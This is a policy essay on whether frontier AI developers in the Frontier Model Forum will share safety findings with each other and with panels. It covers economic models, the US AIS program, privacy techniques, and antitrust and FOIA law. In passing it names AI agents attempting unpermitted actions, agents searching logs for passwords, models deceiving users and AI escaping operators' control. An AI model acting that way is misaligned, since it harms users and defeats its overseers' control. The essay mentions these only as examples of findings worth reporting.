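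The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, and its published terms mention no penalty for withholding information. The Forum's May 2026 brief describes information sharing as reciprocal and dependent on trust, which covers how members should behave more than what happens if they don't. Six firms whose safety teams work together may need little more than that to share routine findings.

Sharing can also reduce the amount of evidence that exists. In the model, firms that share never spend more on their own security than they would alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm relies on its partner and cuts its own spending, which raises its chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it loses. AI developers that divide up the testing could save money in the same way, but a panel would then have fewer independent results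 to compare.

### Rivals who gain from each other's candor

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers' reactions. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because the information may leak and frighten its customers. But customers trust a firm more if they know it learns from its rivals' mistakes, so each firm's sharing can increase demand for the other's product. When it does, one firm's sharing induces the other to share more. When it reduces that demand instead, the only symmetric equilibrium is no sharing.

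For AI, whether this effect is positive or negative probably depends on the finding. A warning that helps every developer block a dangerous request protects the whole industry's reputation, since the public may not distinguish one chatbot from another. But a finding that one company's model deceives users could send customers to its rivals, and the company will expect that.

In the model, firms with more similar products also share more, because sharing softens price competition between them, which helps the firms but is worse for their customers. Firms share more, too, when one of them commits first, because the other can see the commitment and respond to it. If this holds for the FMF, a large member that promised to pool every result of a certain kind, good or bad, might draw similar promises from the others. But the model assumes that a firm gains on balance from the first bit of sharing,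 so it cannot show that firms with embarrassing findings would start sharing.

Gal-Or and Ghose also find that an alliance maximizing its members' joint profits shares more information than the firms would if each acted alone, because it considers what one member's information is worth to another. It still shares less than would be best for society, because it ignores the benefit to consumers. The FMF is an alliance of this type, and it has no commercial reason to count the benefit to readers of a panel's report.

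### A test in US cybersecurity

The United States has run a voluntary sharing program long enough to check some of this. Since 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has operated Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Companies and government agencies use this free service to exchange "indicators", machine-readable signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address.

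A firm that fears only exposure should have little reason to withhold indicators from AIS. An indicator describes an attacker and doesn't reveal a fault in the contributor's own product, so *L* is small for most contributors. CISA also anonymizes sources and needs a private contributor's consent before identifying it to other federal agencies.

The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews the program every two years. The Record quotes its 2024 review, which found that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and sharing of indicators fell by 93%. The next review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extends the figures to 2024.

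| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants and the volume of indicators hardly move together. Half the participants left in 2021, but the volume fell by only 18%. In 2022 another 15 left and the volume fell by 92%, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them. The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million.

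A few participants gave nearly everything and the rest mostly received, as the theory of free riding predicts. The earlier reviews are consistent with this. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) attributes the feed's poor quality partly to the limited number of participants who contributed indicators. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), the agencies and companies interviewed said that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. Such a feed gives members little in return for contributing, so *B* is low, and the feed stays poor because few contribute.

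The Record reports more ordinary official reasons for the collapse. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data, and attributed most of the fall in volume to the federal agency that stopped sharing, which cited unspecified security concerns. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* gives the same two explanations. Security concerns count against sharing in the inequality, even though the agency that had them was part of the government and had no market share to protect. CISA officials told the inspector general in 2025 that some federal bodies didn't want to spend resources on preparing their knowledge for outsiders and that others thought they had nothing of value to offer, neither of which is quite free riding.

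The private participants who spoke to the inspector general called AIS useful. But only 10 of the 135 organizations approached gave feedback, and satisfied organizations were probably more likely to respond.

The FMF has only six members, so each can notice if another contributes nothing, which is hard among the hundreds in AIS. But the FMF asks for information about faults in the members' own models, which is much more awkward to hand over than a hacker's internet address. One departure could also matter a great deal in such a small group. If the one or two firms with the strongest models supplied most of the findings on dangerous capabilities and then left, the pool would lose its main source of those findings, yet the total number of contributions might hardly change because the other firms could keep sharing jailbreaks.

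### When the interests coincide

In April 2026 the FMF's channel proved useful for protecting its members' business. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorized copying of their models. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* credits the story to Bloomberg. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, so most of the detail comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

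The inequality explains this. Copying requires large volumes of requests, and each company sees only the requests that reach its own servers, so a rival's list of suspicious accounts is valuable. *L* is close to zero because a company whose model was copied is a victim and has no failure to admit, so each firm could sign its contribution and lose almost nothing. US officials have estimated that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, but that figure also comes from an unnamed source, and the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

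There is also a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and someone could use it for things the original would refuse. Either motive could have led to the same action, so the episode can't show which one drove the firms. It does show that fierce rivals can use the FMF to exchange sensitive information when they benefit from it.

The companies were also willing to tell governments about copying. In February 2026 OpenAI had sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, and Anthropic had publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A government can offer something in return, by acting against the copiers or relaxing the rules on what rivals may tell each other. The people familiar with the matter said uncertainty about antitrust law, which Meserole would raise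 with Congress in June, was still limiting the exchange. A panel assessing AI for the whole world, including China, could offer no such help, and the companies can't expect it to take their side.

### What the FMF says deters sharing

The FMF's brief warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that uncertainty about what the law allows makes this worse. Penalties and liability belong in *L*, and competitive disadvantage is *C*. The brief says much less about *B*. It warns that a vague mandate can produce too much low-value information and too little of what matters, but it doesn't discuss members who take more than they give or who choose to share their least embarrassing findings.

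The brief's firmest advice is on the law. It argues that organizations "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing forum triggers a duty to report to a regulator. The FMF has an interest in making this argument, since its members would have to do the reporting. The argument is still sound as far as it goes, and the inequality supports it. If 60 of the 100 in *L* came from the regulator's reaction, and sharing with the pool automatically informed the regulator, the firm would lose that 60 for certain, and no plausible *B* would offset it.

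But a reporting duty can also make sharing easier if the event triggers it, rather than the act of sharing. The regulator then knows about the event whatever the firm tells the pool, so sharing can expose the firm only to the remaining 40. Even with a one-in-six chance of attribution, the cost of sharing is 6.7 + 10 = 16.7, and the firm that kept silent in the first example now shares. So Gordon and colleagues, who count regulation among the possible incentives, and the FMF, which warns against badly designed duties, could both be right.

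The argument doesn't apply to near misses like the blocked coding agent. A regulator would probably not hear of those, so the firm still risks losing all of *L* by mentioning one.

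## Whether six firms' evidence can be made anonymous

The FMF publishes its list of members, so a safety finding with the company's name removed still has only six possible sources. Even a one-in-six chance of being identified by a guess can be too risky for a firm, and most readers can improve on those odds by combining the finding with published numbers and announcements.

### Working out the source

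Suppose a consortium of six firms announces a total of 40 incidents last year in which a member's AI agent tried to do something it had no permission to do. Five of the firms have also published their own counts, which add up to 33. Anyone can subtract and learn that the sixth firm had 7.

A member can do part of this without any published counts, because it knows its own count. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, calculated how much a published average reveals about one contributor's salary. The target's protection depends on the number of "spectators", meaning contributors who are neither the target nor working with the attacker. The attacker's own salary makes no difference, since the attacker can subtract it. With a realistic spread of salaries, five spectators keep the drop in the attacker's uncertainty about the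 target's salary below 5%, and 24 bring it down to 1%.

A total from all six FMF members mixes each firm's count with five others. To an outsider, all five are unknown, but another member knows its own count, which leaves four, and two members who compare notes leave only three. Incident counts are harder to hide than salaries because they can be very small. A total of 1 shows that five of the firms had none, and a total of 0 reveals every firm's count.

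Repeating the calculation weakens anonymity further. If a member leaves and the consortium republishes last year's total without that firm, the difference between the two totals is the firm's count, even though it took no part in the second calculation. Baccarini and colleagues find that contributors are safest when about half of them change between rounds, in which case the second round reveals only about 30% as much about each one as the first. The FMF couldn't do this, since there are too few frontier developers to replace half its members. It does hope to bring in other companies, but if they joined one at a time, a running total published before and after each arrival would reveal the newcomer's count to date.

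Even without a number to subtract, the context of some findings identifies the firm. Only one company can have built the first model to reach a given danger threshold, and that company often tells the public itself. In April 2026, readers would have recognized Anthropic's Mythos in an anonymous note about an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability.

A firm's vocabulary can be enough to identify it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to try to inform governments if one of its models reaches a "CCL" that poses a serious unmitigated risk. CCL stands for critical capability level, which is Google DeepMind's term, so deleting the company's name from that sentence would do very little to hide its identity.

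A firm therefore wants to protect more than individual records. It may want to hide that it took part, or how capable its newest model is. In *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who promises privacy should specify the asset, the observer, the channel, the permitted disclosure, the guarantee and the evidence for it. The observer matters a great deal here because a rival, a journalist and a regulator start with different knowledge. Kotevska and colleagues also list privacy guarantees for whole institutions among the problems that still need research.

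### Adding numbers without showing them

A consortium can publish its members' total number of incidents without collecting each firm's count. It can do this with secret sharing, a technique from the branch of cryptography called secure multi-party computation. Suppose firms A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. They agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, so that 104 counts as 4.

Each firm splits its count into three pieces. Firm A's count is 104, so it picks 61 and 28 at random and makes the third piece 15. It keeps the 61 and sends the 28 to B and the 15 to C. The others do the same with their own counts. Each firm then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result.

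| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 61 | 28 | 15 | 4 |
| B's count | 35 | 90 | 82 | 7 |
| C's count | 47 | 19 | 36 | 2 |
| Announced | 43 | 37 | 33 | 13 |

The announced numbers add up to 113, which counts as 13, the correct total. Firm B has seen only one piece of A's count, the 28, and A was equally likely to send 28 whatever its count was. Apart from the total, the consortium's staff have seen nothing that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

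But B and C can still work out A's count together by subtracting their own counts, 7 and 2, from the total of 13, which leaves 4. Secret sharing hides the counts during the calculation but doesn't limit what the total reveals.

In the best-known real use, the Boston Women's Workforce Council measures the Boston area's gender and racial wage gaps every two years, using payroll data that employers volunteer. According to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), the university's software splits each employer's data into many pieces and masks them with random numbers. The council's director, Kim Borman, credits the platform's security for employers' willingness to take part.

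According to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, the council's first report, in 2016, covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees, and its 2017 report covered 114 companies. The latest round used 125,000 employee records from 101 organizations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, while the racial gap grew from 27 cents to 31. The council did not publish individual employers' figures.

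This evidence is useful, and probably no employer would have published it alone, but it has limits. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who worked on the analysis, said the data could not show why men's pay had fallen while women's stayed stable. Because participation is voluntary, readers also can't easily tell how much of a change in the averages comes from different employers taking part. A panel that received only totals from AI developers would have the same difficulty, with far fewer contributors.

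### Seven companies and fifty incidents

A test in cybersecurity is closer to the FMF's situation. MIT researchers built a system called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) to pool data on companies' losses from cyberattacks. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies contributed 50 security incidents. Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* reports six firms and a little over 49 incidents. The system calculates on encrypted data, and nobody can read the result until every participant has used its own key. This protects the firms, but it also lets any one of them block the result.

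The pilot produced lessons that companies normally keep to themselves. Every firm said it blocked unauthorized ports, the openings through which computers exchange data with a network, yet attacks through such ports had caused some of the largest losses. But because the answer was unanimous, anyone who knew which companies took part would also know what each had said. The FMF's members are public, so a statement that all six had failed some test would reveal that each of them had failed it.

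Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, showed that the system's published totals did not give its participants adequate privacy. He used linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows. Every published statistic is a constraint, and a few together can leave a very narrow range for a participant's count. Suppose the six-firm consortium announces its total of 40, along with a highest count of 20 and a lowest of 3. A member that had 8 can deduce that the remaining four firms had exactly 3 each, because 40 − 20 − 8 = 12 and none can be below 3.

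SCRAM's creators knew their sample was small, and in Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* they say that a larger one would reduce the chance of revealing the size of a single incident. They also report that many companies wanted to see the first results before contributing, so the pilot used the few that were willing. MIT's researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies eventually. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than that, so a consortium can't solve the problem by growing.

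### Hiding a firm with random noise

A consortium can also add carefully calibrated random noise to the total before publishing it. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use this method, called differential privacy. Its guarantee compares two datasets that are identical except that only one includes a particular incident or firm. The probability of publishing any given result from one dataset is at most *e*^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter and a smaller value means better protection. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so the published number should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the incident or firm was included.

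In the most common version, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*/ε, where *s* is the most that one incident or one firm can change the total. One incident changes it by 1, so hiding an incident at ε = 0.5 takes a standard deviation of about 2.8. The published number will then be within 6 of the true 40 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Someone who subtracts the five public counts can still estimate the silent firm's count, but only as 7, give or take 6.

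That firm would rather hide its whole contribution. If each member may report up to 10 incidents, *s* is 10, and the noise rises to about 28. The published total would then be within 60 of the truth 95% of the time, which here means between −20 and 100. It would be negative about one time in fifteen. A firm with 18 incidents would also have to report only 10, so the total would be too low even before anyone added noise.

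The consortium could choose a larger ε to reduce the noise. At ε = 5, the noise needed to hide a firm falls back to 2.8, but a result can then be up to 148 times as likely with the firm's data as without it, which is very weak protection. Frequent publication also weakens the guarantee, because four quarterly totals at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 2 for the year.

With more contributors, the difficulty mostly disappears. A hundred firms averaging the same number of incidents would total about 667, and noise of 28 would change that by only about 4%. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written by Near, Darais and colleagues for the US standards agency, warns that noise affects small groups more.

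Magrefty also found existing methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two of his own. One replaces a count with yes-or-no questions that the firms answer partly at random. For example, each developer is asked whether it had more than five incidents, and secretly flips a coin. On heads it tells the truth, and on tails it flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A firm that answers yes can always attribute its answer to the coin. But if four of the six should truthfully say yes, a panel's estimate would typically be off by about two firms, a large error in a group of six.

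His other method is to group similar values and publish a summary of each group, for example that three firms had about 3 incidents each and three had about 10. A panel would learn more from this than from one noisy total. The firms with the higher counts might like it less, because readers would start guessing who they were.

### What a panel needs to know

These methods are for numbers, and much of the evidence a panel wants isn't a simple number. Suppose a member reports that its model helped novices complete 30% more steps of a laboratory procedure. A panel would need to know which version of the model the testers used, how they chose the novices, what help the comparison group had, and whether the safeguards were on. Without those details, the panel couldn't tell whether the result came from a product that millions of people use or an experimental model that the company will never release.

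The same details narrow down the source. In a hypothetical case, all six members tested a model on biology, but only four had a new model that spring. Two of those four tested it with novices in a real laboratory, and only one did so with the safeguards off. Each detail is harmless by itself, but together they identify the company. The framework with the "CCL" offers governments almost exactly this kind of information: the model's relevant characteristics, the evaluation's design and results, any robustness tests, and plans for reducing the risk. It is sensible to give governments these details in confidence. A consortium that removed them all would protect its member but leave the panel with a claim it couldn't assess.

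How much anonymity costs depends on what the consortium releases.

| Product | Invented example | What anonymity removes | What a panel could do with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Six members had 40 incidents | Most of the accuracy, if the noise has to hide a whole firm | Give a rough scale at best |
| Qualitative lesson | Agents search log files for passwords | Very little, if the problem is common | Repeat the test on a public model |
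| Capability result | A model helped novices complete 30% more steps | The model, the test and the safeguards | Almost nothing |

The lesson is still useful when it is anonymous because a panel doesn't have to trust its source. If agents really do search log files for passwords, an independent researcher can test this by setting up the same situation with an open-weight model, and the panel could then cite the researcher. It still wouldn't know how often the problem occurs or whether it is worse in the newest models, but it would know what to investigate. A count can't be reproduced this way, because it describes past events inside particular companies.

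A capability result describes one model, so it loses most of its meaning if the model isn't named. Delaying disclosure would help the company, because revealing last year's weakness does less harm once a better model has replaced the old one, but it would also make the evidence less relevant to a panel.

These differences match the categories in the FMF's agreement quite closely. A jailbreak can be shared as a lesson, with the company's name removed and the prompt made more general, but a capability of concern is usually a result about one model. The examples of sharing the FMF has made public are mostly defensive, perhaps partly because defensive information is easier to anonymize.

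No consortium appears to have solved this for AI incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, lists "privacy-preserving incident sharing mechanisms" as a suggested project. It proposes combining anonymization and aggregation with access controls so that firms could share details with trusted peers or coordinating bodies.

### Keeping the name and hiding the rest

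Some firms have shared results under their own names instead. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes. Readers knew which company had tested which model, so they could judge and dispute the results. Testing only public models limited what either company could lose.

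For sensitive models, the company and the tester could keep their material secret from each other and agree on what to reveal. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial by Anthropic, the UK government's AI institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The three put a model and a biology dataset inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that shields its contents from whoever runs the machine. Certificates from the enclave proved that it had run only the evaluation code that both Anthropic and the institute had approved. The evaluation took under two hours.

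The participants used GPT-2, an old and public model, and a public dataset, because they were testing the procedure. Much larger models would need a bigger setup. The approach still suits capability results better than anonymity does, since the institute would know which model it was testing and how, without the company handing over the model or the institute revealing its questions about bioweapons. The company could also refuse any particular test.

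The FMF's brief on information sharing describes something similar for governments, without the cryptography. In its example, a single developer briefs an agency about a new capability or early results from its own red-teaming, so the agency would know whose model was involved.

### Whether the numbers are true

None of these methods checks whether the numbers a firm enters are true. If firm B in the secret-sharing example enters 0 instead of 7, the three firms will correctly add their inputs but get a total of 6 instead of 13. Secrecy makes the lie harder to catch because nobody sees B's zero next to the other counts, and random noise makes it harder still.

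The Boston study also relies on its contributors' honesty, since businesses reported their own wage data, as the Jamaica Plain Gazette noted of the first report. But payroll data is fairly well defined. Every employee has a salary on record, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* explains that employers sort staff into categories similar to those they use for federal employment reports. To mislead the council, an employer would have to falsify data it already keeps for other purposes.

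AI incidents have no such common definition. One firm might count every command that its monitoring software blocked, while another counts only attempts to reach the internet. A firm that watches its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a count of 7 could come from a safer model or a worse monitor. The panel could ask about these differences if it knew which firm had reported what, but from the total of 40 alone it can't even tell that the firms were counting different things.

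An auditor could check each firm's logs against an agreed definition and sign the count, and the software could reject unsigned numbers. Rivals would still learn only the total. But the auditor would know every firm's count, so the firms would again have to trust an outsider, which the cryptography had made unnecessary. Even an honest auditor could confirm only that a count matched the logs, which don't include incidents the firm's monitoring missed.

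## Antitrust, disclosure law and liability

Before a company shares a safety finding, its lawyers will ask whether telling competitors would break antitrust law, whether a government that received the finding might have to publish it, and whether someone suing the company could obtain it. Their answers affect what companies share and how widely recipients pass it on.

### What competitors may tell each other

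Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to fix prices or divide up customers violate the Act whatever their reasons. Courts judge most exchanges of information more leniently, under a "rule of reason" that weighs their harms and benefits to competition. An exchange becomes risky when it helps rivals predict what the others will do, because they can then compete less without agreeing to.

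| What one developer tells another | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, costs or terms offered to customers | High | Rivals could stop undercutting each other |
| Release dates or planned computing capacity | High | Rivals could hold back together |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Uncertain | They show a danger, but also what a future product can do |
| A jailbreak, an attacker's methods or a fix | Low | They help each firm defend its own models |
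| Old or combined incident figures | Low if nobody can trace them to a firm | They reveal little about anyone's plans |

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is technical, unlike the prices, output and business plans that worry the agencies.

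AI developers can rely on that reasoning only in part. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, exchanges about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques resemble cybersecurity sharing, while discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment are closer to what antitrust law prohibits. Of the information covered by the FMF's agreement, vulnerabilities and threats are therefore fairly safe to share, but capabilities of concern are more doubtful. A warning that a model in training has become much better at hacking also reveals something to rivals about the next product, so a cautious lawyer has most reason to hesitate over the findings that panels most need.

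The European Commission drew similar lines in its 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors). It treats exchanges of pricing intentions, production capacity, commercial strategy and future product features that matter to consumers as restrictions of competition by their nature, so it need not prove that they had any effect. A company can also break the rules just by receiving a rival's plans, because the Commission presumes that a firm which stayed in the market used them unless it openly distanced itself. The rules still apply if the information passes through a trade association.

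The Commission is much less concerned about old data, and about combined data that nobody can trace to a particular firm. Six companies will struggle to make their combined data untraceable, because with so few contributors a member may be able to estimate a rival's count from the total.

US companies have also lost their general guide. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had described "safety zones" where the agencies would not normally object. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May without issuing one. (This is a newsletter, and a skeptical one, but it quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson making much the same complaint, that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark".)

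### The 2015 Act and its lapses

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress gave companies firmer protection than the agencies' 2014 statement, which describes only how the agencies intend to use their discretion. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes, and they can rely on the Act against anyone who sues.

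Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the other protections. The Act shields companies from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information connected with a threat. Shared information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Sharing it does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. Federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity.

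The Act's definitions cover security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, so they plausibly include a jailbreak that makes an agent hand over a customer's files. It is less clear that they include a jailbreak that extracts advice on pathogens, because the Act's "security controls" protect computer systems and data. They almost certainly exclude a test result showing that a model helps novices in a laboratory.

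Companies have also had to keep track of the Act's expiry dates. It expired after ten years, at the end of September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. On November 12 Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the law President Trump signed on February 3 renewed it until September 30 and backdated the renewal to the original expiry. In September a stopgap funding measure extended it to December 11, 2026.

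Long-term renewal of the Act has stalled. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to an otherwise bipartisan effort. Paul chairs the committee responsible and wants to add free-speech provisions. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act through 2035. On November 1, 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep that provision, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version of the bill.

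These lapses help test how much legal protection matters. If companies shared only because the Act protected them, sharing should have fallen sharply in October 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the effect on data sharing seems to have been limited. The test is weak, because the gap lasted about six weeks and many companies probably expected Congress to fill it. The government's Automated Indicator Sharing service offers stronger evidence, because it lost more than half its participants between 2020 and 2022, while all the Act's protections were in force. Legal protection may remove a deterrent, but companies still need a reason to share.

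### The waiver dispute of 2026

In June 2026, the FMF's director, Meserole, asked Congress to clarify what antitrust and export-control law allow firms to share. He did not ask for an exemption. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when the benefits are demonstrable.

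In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he cited airlines as competitors that help one another on safety. The same day, FTC chairman Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since regulation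 could keep new competitors out.

Much of this dispute concerns agreements to slow down, not the sharing of evidence. If six developers agree to delay their next models, customers get fewer or later products, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead (2026) therefore warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. A safety motive may not save such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Developers who warn each other about a jailbreak don't need a safety defense, because they haven't restricted competition.

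Antitrust specialists mostly see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concrete concern. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a formal exemption, even for coordinated slowdowns. But many wanted guidance, including business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

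A friendly regulator can't stop a private lawsuit. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow improvements to their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had no leaked documents and built the case from executives' public statements. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. The suit concerns pace, not the FMF's pool, but a general counsel who reads it may conclude that publicly asking the government for clarity is itself dangerous.

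Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July that would settle part of the question. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information about AI that helps people build chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, escapes its operators' control or is vulnerable to theft. This would include the capability findings that the 2015 Act does not cover. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

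The exemption is narrow. A company would have to raise it as a defense after being sued, and prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. It would also have to restrict how its own staff could use the information it received. Information exchanges could probably meet these conditions, since the FMF already limits recipients to defined uses. Passing a finding to a panel might also qualify, because the permitted purposes include evaluating and analyzing a risk.

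The bill's prospects are unclear. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the text came from Schiff and Banks. Opponents see any exemption as a gift to the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse".

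### What a regulator may have to publish

If the FMF passed some of its pooled information to a US federal agency, anyone could request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 would let the agency withhold confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The leading case on information that companies volunteer, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), concerned a consortium.

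After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collected reports of safety-related events at their plants. The reports drew on candid comments from plant staff. INPO sent them to its members and gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC did not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a nuclear safety campaign group, asked the NRC for the reports and sued when it refused.

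The case went back and forth for years because the legal test at the time fit it poorly. Under that test, which the federal appeals court in Washington set in 1974, commercial information was confidential only if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to get in the future, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The NRC had the power to demand the reports, so the campaigners could argue that it would still get them if they were published. Appeals panels twice overturned rulings in the NRC's favor.

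The full court then reheard the case and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies must hand over. For information they volunteer, it adopted an easier test, which lets an agency withhold information that the supplier would not customarily release to the public. INPO did not release its reports, so they stayed private.

The campaigners had warned that an agency and an industry could use voluntary submission to keep secret information that the agency had the power to demand. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, objecting that no judge would now check whether the supplier's custom was reasonable.

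The Supreme Court relaxed the test for compelled information in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food-stamp program, and a trade association for grocers fought the release. By six votes to three, the Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private, both customarily and in fact, and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential. (Since 2016 FOIA has also required agencies to foresee some harm from release before they withhold a record, and how much that demands for commercial information is still a matter of argument.)

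These rulings answer much of Meserole's question about when volunteered information could become public. If the FMF voluntarily gave an agency a finding after getting a written promise of confidentiality, a journalist's FOIA request for the finding would probably fail. Fear of FOIA is therefore a weak reason for a consortium to share nothing with the government.

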